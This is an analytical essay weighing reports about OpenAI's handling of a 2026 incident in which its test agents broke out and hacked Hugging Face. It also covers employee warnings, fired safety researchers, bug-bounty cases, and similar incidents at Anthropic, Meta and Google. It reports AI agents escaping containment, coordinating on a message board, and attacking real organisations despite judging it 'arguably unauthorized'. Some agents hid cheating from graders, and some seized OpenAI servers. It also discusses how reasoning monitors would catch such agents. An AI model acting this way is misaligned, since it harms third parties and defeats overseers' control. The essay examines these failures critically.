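Almost all of this comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That period would exclude all of these early signals, while the longer one Casar gave would include the June and July alerts.

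### The Reuters investigation

The five people who spoke to Reuters for its November 4 investigation said the warnings went back much further, to before the launch of ChatGPT. According to AsiaOne's copy of the story, the employees argued that lax controls would let outsiders, including foreign governments, learn about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. They worried about the shared code repository and about research documents that the company kept on GitHub, a site for storing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

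These concerns were about the theft of secrets, which is a separate problem from monitoring models, so Reuters' sources do not corroborate the two employees' complaint about monitoring. They do offer some evidence of how management responds to warnings. They said the concerns reached top management, and that some employees concluded management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. However, people whose requests have failed often think poorly of the reasons. Some of the five may also have spoken to the Times, so adding the two groups together could count the same people twice.

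OpenAI's rebuttal about restricted repositories and model weights answers part of the complaint, but it describes the company as it is now, and the complaints go back more than four years. One of Reuters' sources agreed that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work. If it did so after employees complained, somebody eventually listened. That would fit the two employees' milder charge, that OpenAI acts too slowly, better than the charge that it ignores people. The reassignment of engineers to security work in August also fits the milder charge better.

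A manager who reasonably gave the complaint a low priority in 2022 could still have been wrong to leave it there in 2026. OpenAI's shared repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

The arrest of the engineer accused of planting a recording device gives the employees' fears a little more support. According to a court filing, he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If the allegation is true, the company had given an untrustworthy insider an easy way to search for sensitive material, though travel plans are very different from research secrets.

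### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is more likely than any of these events to affect whether employees speak up. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, two days after the Times report, and OpenAI defended the decision at more length on October 9. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Nobody has shown that the dismissals were connected to the Times report.

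OpenAI first said that the three safety team members it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company told Fortune, which published the article, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the breach.

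The researchers published a letter on October 8, and OpenAI replied on social media the next morning. It wrote that it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". The company added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but it gave no details of what each researcher had done.

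The researchers gave a separate explanation for each case. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives the fullest version. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

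Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her the access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

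Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice when it goes wrong. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He is inferring the company's motives, whereas Korbak and Wang were reporting what OpenAI had told them.

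The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information about whether OpenAI's new models were becoming harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their work. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

Constantin gives another possible reason. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. If the chats concerned the breach, OpenAI had a legitimate objection, since state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. But many people use disappearing messages as a routine precaution, and their use does not show whether anyone shared a secret. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

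The letter is surprisingly favourable to OpenAI on whether the company listens to its staff. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the week of their dismissal, employees could raise safety concerns and "disagree openly", and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They had a reason to describe this culture warmly, since they wanted OpenAI to return to it, but people who have just lost their jobs rarely flatter their employer. They also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a public petition about controlling the speed of AI development. That many people probably wouldn't have signed if they had expected to be fired for it.

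This does not contradict the two employees in the Times report, who also seem to have felt free to write to executives but complained about what happened after they wrote. Together, the two accounts suggest that before October it was fairly easy to speak up at OpenAI but much harder to get anything changed. Robinson's complaint that staff were too busy to consider big changes would help explain why.

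The researchers fear that their former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". They had already left when they wrote this, so their evidence is second-hand, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. An abrupt dismissal without a detailed explanation worries anyone who does similar work, because they cannot tell which part of the work was the offence. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying little about former employees, but it could still set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, as the letter asks.

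The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but none of them says that OpenAI dismissed them for complaining internally about how it monitored tests. Their case is better evidence about the risks of talking to outsiders than about how executives respond to emailed warnings. But they addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies, so the committee has now received a written warning about OpenAI's safety culture, whatever it knew about the earlier emails.

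### The Preparedness team

OpenAI has also reorganised the people a worried employee might have turned to. Its Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

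The dispute is largely about the word "disbanded", since in both accounts separate senior people are in charge of separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI still had people with the title of preparedness lead in September, including Micah Carroll, which gives its denial some support.

One argument against OpenAI's decision to divide up its work on catastrophic risks is that no single team sees all the risks together. The events before the breach strengthen this argument, because different people at OpenAI had seen different parts of the problem. A dedicated team also makes clear who is responsible for saying that a model is too dangerous, so employees know whom to approach and regulators whom to question. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment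 and AGI readiness. In its August review, only weeks after dividing up the work on catastrophic risks, OpenAI promised to centralise its response to incidents.

The argument in favour is that a central safety team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". Specialists who work beside the engineers may spot problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. They all report to Jain, so one person can still follow all their work. The old team also existed when the two employees sent their emails, and it evidently did not ensure that executives acted on them.

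In August, The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI has done fairly well by that standard. It announced the September pause in training itself, though The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. But Congress and the press were watching OpenAI closely by then, so its conduct that month is a poor guide to how the arrangement will work when nobody is looking.

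### The records that would settle it

OpenAI probably holds most of the records that would settle the dispute. The most useful would be the two employees' emails, with their dates, recipients and full replies. These would show whether executives asked anyone to check the monitoring before replying. A reply about the release schedule looks much worse if nobody investigated afterwards.

Board minutes would help check both the Times report and the Reuters investigation. Reuters' sources say employees took their fears about theft to the board, so the minutes should mention those fears. If they do not, either the sources are mistaken or the directors did not think the matter important enough to record. Minutes of the Safety and Security Committee would show whether it heard about the monitoring complaint, and Calvin's argument about the restructuring partly depends on that.

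The emails and minutes might not show whether the two employees' experience was typical. That would require a record of when employees raised each concern, who decided how to handle it, and what changed. Suppose, for illustration, that staff raised 200 concerns in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI had properly resolved 180 of them within a month, the two employees' experience would look unusual. If it had resolved only 20, the problem would be worse than the word "pattern" suggests. A real count would have to give more weight to serious concerns, because a company can improve its figures by fixing trivial problems quickly. It would also have to include concerns raised in emails and chat messages, since the two employees may not have used a formal channel.

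California may obtain some of these records through its lawsuit, but OpenAI could say now, without publishing any emails, whom the internal team told in late May and what that person did.

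## Whether OpenAI acts on flaws reported by outsiders

Unlike the two employees, the security researchers in the Times report were able to publish their own accounts. Those accounts and OpenAI's rules for handling reports allow a partial check on Pusateri's claim that the company acts immediately on flaws reported by independent researchers. They support the claim well in one of the two cases the Times described, but rather poorly in the other.

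### Hacktron

On July 25, four days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, three researchers from Hacktron broke into OpenAI. They found that an attacker could take over the ChatGPT account of anyone who had logged in to OpenAI's public help forum, along with their account on Codex, the company's coding tool. Some of those people were OpenAI staff. Users often connect these accounts to other services, so the flaw could also have exposed email and Slack messages, though the researchers did not look. One employee's account gave them access to OpenAI's internal code, which they proved by proposing a harmless change to it before stopping.

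Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini sent their first report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on a Saturday, according to their timeline in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). By 15:30 they had added proof of access to an employee's account. OpenAI replied at 22:49 that it had fixed its side of the problem, and the researchers thanked the company for its "fast resolution of this issue".

That is hard to reconcile with the Times's general statement that OpenAI at first disregarded the researchers who contacted it. In the article's fuller passage on Hacktron, as 凤凰网 gives it, the complaint is only that OpenAI began by questioning the researchers' methods. OpenAI seems to have objected to how they found the flaw but still fixed it the same day.

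The objection had some merit, because another company, Discourse, hosts the forum on its own servers, and OpenAI's bounty rules explicitly excluded testing there. OpenAI could hardly give anyone permission to break into a supplier's computers. The researchers also entered the employee's account after they filed their first report. But OpenAI was in a weak position that week to complain about unauthorised access. In the researchers' defence, a criminal would not have respected the exclusion, and companies often underrate a flaw until someone demonstrates what it gives access to.

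Stuckey, the security chief, expressed the objection badly. The reporters saw messages in a shared Slack channel in which he commented on how far Hacktron had gone to demonstrate the flaw. 凤凰网 translates his comment as something close to "truly sad", or even "pathetic", while 杨 has "truly regrettable", so the Chinese translations don't make clear how insulting he was. Pedhapati said the researchers felt that OpenAI was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and on September 1 the company paid $6,500. It specified that the award was for the flaw on its own side, "not the actions against Discourse", so it evidently still disapproved of the method.

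OpenAI says on its security page that it values "the input of hackers acting in good faith". One irritable message, followed by an apology, is weak evidence against that. But researchers who expect a scolding may sell a flaw or publish it without warning the company, and they take a message from the head of security more seriously than one from a junior employee.

### The Objective-See Foundation

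The second case went less well for OpenAI. In September the Objective-See Foundation, which studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw in the ChatGPT app for Mac computers. Malicious software already on the computer could have used the flaw to read all the user's chats and interact with their browser sessions unnoticed. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Expose Chat Logs, WIRED Reports* (2026), an attacker could also have made the app run commands that appeared to come from OpenAI's software. Wardle, the foundation's software analyst, told Wired that the flaw was "insanely trivial" to exploit.

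Wardle said his team's report made no progress in the official bounty programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who all answered promptly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500. *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions* (Loupia, 2026) dates the fix to September 25, four days before the Times published. The article therefore did not force the fix, though the reporters may already have been asking questions.

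Wardle's team filed the report in September, so the whole process took less than four weeks. That is quick by industry standards, though it is not "immediately". Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days to fix them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its own policy on vulnerability reports. In that policy, OpenAI (2025) says it aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It promises updates when there is "noteworthy information to share" and sets no deadline for a fix. An automatic receipt might count as acknowledgment. OpenAI could therefore have followed the policy while Wardle waited, in which case the policy requires too little of the company.

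Wardle also said that OpenAI acknowledged the flaw in its release notes without giving details. OpenAI says in the same policy that it will generally give important flaws in software it distributes, such as a Mac app, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and link the entry to an advisory. It is unclear whether OpenAI did so here. If it did, users and other researchers could look up what had been wrong.

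OpenAI had received a similar report about the same app two years earlier. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024) reports that a developer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, found that the app stored conversations unencrypted on the computer, and that OpenAI then issued an update. Moonlock's *ChatGPT for macOS allowed any malware to access your chats* adds that OpenAI dismissed his report and fixed the problem only after the press covered it. Moonlock is a security vendor and has some interest in alarming Mac users, but its account resembles Wardle's in that reporting exposed chats through the official channel failed and another route worked.

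One possible explanation is that the people who sort these reports do not take such flaws very seriously, because the attacker must already have a program running on the victim's computer. That view is defensible, since malicious software can usually do plenty of damage without exploiting ChatGPT. But people tell chatbots a great deal, and macOS is supposed to stop one program from accessing another's data without permission. I would give a flaw that exposes years of private conversations much more than the lowest priority.

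### What OpenAI paid

When OpenAI's bug bounty began in 2023, it paid between $200 and $20,000 for each valid flaw, according to Fortune (2023). eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that the company raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. OpenAI reserved the new maximum for high-impact flaws in its infrastructure and products, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The company decides how much to pay within the range, so neither payment broke a rule.

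InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a flaw that exposed the private chats of anyone who opened a certain kind of link. The firm Parameter Labs reported the flaw on October 18. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report that one ChatGPT user's data had leaked to another. OpenAI eventually gave that report its top priority rating.

| Report | What the flaw exposed | Time to a fix | Reward |
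|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron, July | Accounts of forum users, including staff, and internal code | About 14 hours | $6,500 |
| Objective-See, September | Chats and browser sessions on an infected Mac | Less than four weeks | $500 |
| Parameter Labs, October | Private chats of anyone who opened a link | 8 days | $5,000 |
| Uzonyi, 2026 | One user's data to another, by his account | Unclear | $2,000 |

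Wardle received $500, when the maximum reward was $100,000. He considered this low for such a serious flaw and less than he would have expected from other companies. He is an experienced researcher, so his view deserves some weight, but it is only an expectation, and he had an obvious personal stake. His reward was probably smaller than Parameter Labs' partly because the flaw he reported required an infected computer, while theirs required only a click.

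The Hacktron payment is harder to understand. Access to a leading AI company's internal code sounds like exactly what the $100,000 reward was for. OpenAI says it was paying for one of two flaws, and the one in its login system seems to have been useful only to someone who already controlled the forum. Treating the flaws separately is defensible as a way to calculate the reward, but a thief would have valued the combination. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, calls this sort of ethical hacking commonplace, so OpenAI is competing with many other companies for these hackers' attention.

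Paying little for a report is a different failing from responding to it slowly. Pusateri claimed that OpenAI acts on reports, not that it pays well for them, and OpenAI fixed all four of these flaws.

### Friends inside the company

Wardle got his report moving by contacting people he knew. Hacktron's researchers also wrote to friends at OpenAI on X the day they reported their flaw. Those friends may have helped speed up the 14-hour fix, so neither of the Times's two cases clearly shows how OpenAI handles an official report from someone without contacts there.

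Uzonyi, an independent researcher, is more of an outsider. He describes a "triage failure" (triage is the initial sorting of reports by urgency) and says OpenAI's programme had to reopen his submissions before it validated them. Parameter Labs fared much better. It reported a flaw on a Sunday, and by Wednesday OpenAI had confirmed the problem and raised its rating to critical. This was three weeks after the Times report, when OpenAI had good reason to be careful, so the response may show an improvement or may be an exception.

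Sorting these reports is difficult. Bounty programmes receive many that are mistaken, trivial or copied from elsewhere, and someone has to read them all to find the few that matter. OpenAI also faces what Uzonyi calls the ambiguity between hallucination and breach. A chatbot that displays what looks like a stranger's medical record may have leaked it or made it up, and the person reporting it usually can't tell which. OpenAI runs the programme through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for its clients, so some of the delay may have arisen there, though OpenAI would still be responsible for it.

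Pusateri's claim that OpenAI always acts immediately is false if Wardle's account is right. The researchers' charge that OpenAI ignores people at first is also too broad, because OpenAI fixed the flaw Hacktron reported within a day. Two cases are too few to show how OpenAI treats reports in general, and the Times presumably chose them because they were striking. OpenAI's confidentiality rules also prevent many other cases, good and bad, from becoming public. Uzonyi wrote that the company had authorised him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. OpenAI could publish its typical time to a first human reply and the share of valid reports that it initially closed without revealing any flaws.

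### Saxe's assessment

Saxe, the security executive who spoke to the Times, attributed the state of OpenAI's security to fast growth and a focus on competition. The first explanation reflects better on OpenAI, because a company that has grown too fast may be trying to protect itself and failing, while one more interested in beating its rivals has chosen to put security second. The Objective-See case fits the first explanation quite well, since a report that sits in a queue until somebody's friend forwards it to the right team is typical of a company that has outgrown its procedures. Neither case is much evidence for or against the second explanation.

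Pedhapati made the same criticism more specifically. He said OpenAI still had the security habits of a start-up and relied on other companies' services for critical infrastructure instead of building its own tools. He asked why anyone would use Slack for their "nuclear Manhattan Project".

His findings only partly support his argument. One of the flaws was in software from a supplier, but the other was in OpenAI's own login system. The supplier, Discourse, also responded well. It answered Hacktron on the Sunday and had a fix ready by Monday. If OpenAI had written its own forum and messaging service, it would have had two more products to defend, and there is no particular reason to think it would have defended them better. His argument is stronger for the most sensitive research, where a company that believes it is building something comparable to the atomic bomb might accept some inconvenience.

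### Whether these cases bear on the monitoring of models

The flaws were in a forum login and a desktop app, so OpenAI's handling of them is poor evidence of how it monitors its models. Its policy on vulnerability reports excludes model behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks of that kind, which pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. But that programme covers the company's products, and outsiders cannot see whether anyone is monitoring an internal test, so neither programme could have brought OpenAI the warning that its two employees gave.

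The requests also differed in what the company would have to do. Hacktron and Objective-See each reported a demonstrated flaw that engineers could fix in days. Better monitoring meant a permanent expense and perhaps slower tests. An executive might have reported flaws fixed promptly and still put off better monitoring, so even a perfect record with outside researchers would not have disproved the employees' accusation.

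The Hacktron case does bear on containment, which also failed in July. With help from Anthropic's Claude, Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's internal code less than 72 hours after they began studying the forum's software. Bradbury reports that one Claude model could not produce a reliable attack on the forum, but its successor, Opus 5, helped the researchers build one overnight. OpenAI's models had just shown comparable skill against Hugging Face. An agent that had escaped from a test could presumably have reached the company's code the same way, without telling OpenAI about the flaw.

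## Whether haste caused the failures, and whether OpenAI differs from its rivals

Many people who reacted to the Times report took it to mean that OpenAI put release dates ahead of monitoring and that its models escaped as a result. Marcus gave this account, and it also appeared in Sabah's headline. It combines the claims that haste led executives to turn down extra monitoring, that extra monitoring would have caught the breach, and that a slower company would have avoided it. Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, executives could have turned down monitoring because they were in a hurry, even if the monitoring would have missed the agents.

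### Whether haste led executives to turn down monitoring

The only direct evidence of the executives' reasons is their reply that tests had to move quickly so that models came out on time. Because the executives made the decision, their reply is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But busy people often give whatever reason will end the conversation soonest, and an executive who thought extra monitoring was unnecessary or too expensive might also have pointed to the schedule.

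Will DePue's post on X suggests why OpenAI might have hurried. He wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. DePue worked at OpenAI until April, so he may have been there when the two employees sent their emails. However, he was writing about AI leaders in general, and about protecting their technology from hostile countries, not about monitoring tests. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported similar worries among researchers, who thought the industry was moving faster than its safety measures. Their view makes it more likely that OpenAI's executives felt rushed, but is not evidence about this particular decision.

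Reuters added that extra security can delay research and might complicate the huge stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. An upcoming listing gives a company reason to hurry, because it wants its new models to arrive on time, but also reason to be careful, because it wants to avoid a scandal. Altman has since put off OpenAI's listing, and the company has probably lost whatever time it saved by not monitoring these tests.

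Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, attributes to Reuters a report that OpenAI had switched monitoring off for earlier tests. OpenAI says it had never extended its monitoring to tests like the one that led to Hugging Face. That may have been an oversight, but someone has to decide to switch monitoring off. If they did so to save time, that would be strong evidence of haste, though Stanciuc gives no reason for it.

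Schedule pressure probably played a part, since the executives reportedly said so and OpenAI has offered no other account of the exchange. It is less clear whether the executives would have agreed to the monitoring with more time. OpenAI says it thought other work was riskier, and executives who believed that might have refused anyway.

### Whether more monitoring would have caught the breach

The claim that monitoring would have worked has the best support, because OpenAI itself estimates that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day ahead. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had plenty to find, since they wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. Some tried to hide their cheating from the software that graded them, but OpenAI's August review found that they were "highly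 explicit" about this in their reasoning, and that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs its monitors read.

The agents' message board began in a training run in May, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was already monitoring that run. If it was, the monitor either missed the board or raised an alarm that nobody acted on. Even an alarm might not have stopped the test, as the June alert showed.

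The other complication is that the two employees could not have had OpenAI's current monitoring system. They were asking in the spring or earlier, and OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring since the breach. It also says it used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour for its later reviews of past runs. An earlier system might have given less warning, or none.

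A quicker precaution might have worked as well. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, which it had left out of the original tests, and found that the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It calls related experiments with its coding tool preliminary. If the result holds, haste would be a weaker excuse, because executives in a hurry could have made the tests much safer with little delay.

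### Whether a slower company would have avoided it

Poor monitoring let the breach continue unnoticed, but other factors triggered it. One was ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and the longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the board.

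The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. A slower company could have checked for those and removed them, or taught its models that they were allowed to give up. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken. It says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. That is fair, but a company can choose to use fewer tasks and check them better.

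The July restart looks even more like haste, since it came two days after responders discovered the takeover of the software service. A longer wait would have given the leaders responsible more time to learn about the message board. But the agents then got out through a different, unknown flaw, which waiting would not have revealed. OpenAI would have had to search for flaws, as it did in October.

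The September escape complicates the argument about speed. OpenAI was alert by then, but 凤凰网 reported that its new safeguards still failed. This is good evidence that alertness alone doesn't prevent failures, but weaker evidence that slowing down doesn't help, because OpenAI launched three models that month.

Robinson's criticism of trial and error, which Bot Mutiny quotes, suggests that speed may be the wrong thing to argue about. A company that tests half as many models a year, but still learns about each danger only when something goes wrong, will have much the same failures later. Going slower prevents failures only if the company uses the extra time to look for dangers before they cause harm.

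A company can also benefit from being slower than its competitors. Anthropic began checking its own tests only after OpenAI had disclosed the breach, and a developer six months behind both of them could have learned from their mistakes before testing anything as capable. But some company has to go first, so the industry as a whole can't avoid these problems this way.

The claim about slowness is therefore plausible, but it has the least evidence. The best test would be to compare OpenAI with a company that builds equally capable models without hurrying, but there may be no such company.

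### Incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI's three main American competitors have all disclosed that their models attacked real organisations during tests. Anthropic gave the fullest account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model reached the internet and then broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the runs affected the same organisation, so there were three incidents, the earliest in April. In the most serious, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

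Meta said in early August that it was investigating a similar incident. According to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, Meta said one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service. The Information reported that the model had altered another company's internal systems. Google's incidents became public on September 18. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google had confirmed three break-ins by its Gemini model, all in May, after The Wall Street Journal wrote about them.

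| Company | Organisations affected | How the models got online | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, and customers of two other services | Broke out through an unknown flaw | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion; OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible |
| Anthropic | Three | A connection left open by mistake | Anthropic published its own review |
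| Meta | One | A connection left open by mistake | The Information reported it and Meta made a statement |
| Google | Three | A connection left open by mistake | The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it |

One contractor, Irregular, which runs hacking tests for AI companies, was involved in all the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Its test environments had internet access that the companies did not expect. Sabin reports that OpenAI's models were involved in similar incidents with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face breach. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. One misunderstanding repeated across several clients is weaker evidence of industry-wide carelessness than several unrelated failures would be.

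But the companies were still responsible for checking. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) made this point, called such mistakes "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and blamed the industry's testing norms. Anthropic largely accepted the criticism, writing that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. At least one of its incidents went unnoticed for nearly three months or longer.

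This is close to what the two OpenAI employees had complained about, so inadequate monitoring of tests was evidently not unique to OpenAI. Kokotajlo's remark that other companies were not much better looks reasonable on this point. House Democrats also seem to have thought the problem went beyond one company, since 22 of them signed a similar letter to Anthropic in August, according to Stanciuc.

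The rivals' incidents cast much more doubt on the claim that OpenAI is unusually bad than on the claim that haste is to blame. All four companies are competing, and all may have been in too much of a hurry to check their tests.

Anthropic argued that its incidents were "quite different" from OpenAI's. Its models used an open connection, while OpenAI's broke through a barrier. Anthropic's models had also been told that they had no internet access, so they often mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and benefits from the contrast, but the difference in how the models got out is real and important, because a company can close a connection it left open by mistake much more easily than it can contain a model that finds unknown flaws.

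The companies differ less clearly in how their models behaved afterwards. In all four runs affecting the same organisation, an older Claude model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking it. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, and Google's reportedly did too. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but others went ahead despite knowing it was probably wrong.

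Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the incidents showed the importance of training powerful models "to behave responsibly", according to i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026). Irregular described the problem as a fault in its test environment. Both explanations seem right, since either a closed connection or a model that checked whether its target was real would have prevented the break-ins.

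Based on public information, the Hugging Face breach is still the most serious of these cases. The agents cooperated for days, attacked outsiders and took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### Why a count of known cases can mislead

The Times reporters wrote that OpenAI had the most known cases of worrying behaviour, and they counted about a dozen break-ins or attempts. The number of publicly known cases depends on how often a company's models misbehave, but also on how much the company tests them, how hard it looks for trouble and how much of what it finds it discloses.

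Suppose that company A runs a million tests and company B runs 100,000, and that B's models are twice as likely to escape. The figures are invented:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Escapes per 100,000 tests | 2 | 4 |
| Actual escapes | 20 | 4 |
| Escapes the company finds | 15 | 2 |
| Escapes it discloses | 12 | 1 |

B's models escape twice as often as A's for the same amount of testing, but the public would know of 12 escapes at A and only one at B, and would probably conclude that A was far more dangerous. A looks worse because it tests ten times as much, finds three-quarters of its escapes while B finds only half of its own, and discloses more of what it finds.

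Something like this may be true of OpenAI. It says it searched millions of model runs after the breach, from training as well as testing. Anthropic's July review covered far fewer runs, all from hacking tests. Several of OpenAI's incidents began with ordinary work, such as a spreadsheet task or a search for information, and a review like Anthropic's would not have found those incidents.

Anthropic's figures give a rough rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI has not published how many hacking tests it ran, so nobody outside the company can calculate its rate. Google and Meta do not appear to have published totals either. Without those totals, the Times count can't show which company's models are most likely to escape.

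The count may also be too low for OpenAI, which was slow to disclose the German wiki incident that Nolan described. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained that outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts after the limited review by METR and Redwood, and that the operation seemed broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Candour alone therefore does not explain OpenAI's high count. But Google was hardly more forthcoming. Irregular says it notified all the companies concerned in late July, about seven weeks before Google confirmed its incidents.

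### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison would use escapes per thousand tests of the same kind, with one definition of an escape and the same outsiders reading every company's records. It would also have to account for how long each company took to notice and how much harm was done, since one stolen database matters more than a hundred harmless web searches.

Irregular's tests would be a good place to start comparing companies, because several companies' models took them while the same mistake gave the models internet access. Irregular or its clients could publish how many runs each model had, how many attacked something real, and how many of those stopped once the model identified the target as real. The results would still need careful reading, since a model that attacks nobody may be well behaved or may just be bad at hacking.

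Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts of Anthropic's incidents. METR's review of the Hugging Face breach was much more limited. If METR could see all the incident transcripts at all four companies, its findings would be more useful for comparing them than any count based on what they choose to announce.

Some possible differences between the companies would not show up in incident rates. Lovely (2026), in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, argued that OpenAI had broken a taboo that other AI companies had largely respected. He relied on a report in The Information that OpenAI trained its Astra model in a way that made it more capable but harder to understand. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the breach, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

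If the report is accurate, it is a stronger reason to single out OpenAI than the number of incidents. OpenAI's main remedy since July has been software that reads its models' reasoning, and that software is less useful if the reasoning is harder to follow. Hard-to-follow reasoning cannot explain the July breach, however, because the agents' reasoning was easy enough to read and nobody was reading it. Lovely also wrote that Astra took part in seizing OpenAI's research servers, but OpenAI says the model involved was a different one from the same family.

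The Times report was mainly about managers, and comparing models would not show whether OpenAI's managers are worse than those at other companies. Employees at Google, Meta or Anthropic may also have warned about poor monitoring before their own incidents, and their executives may have responded better or in much the same way. No reporter has published such emails from any of the three.
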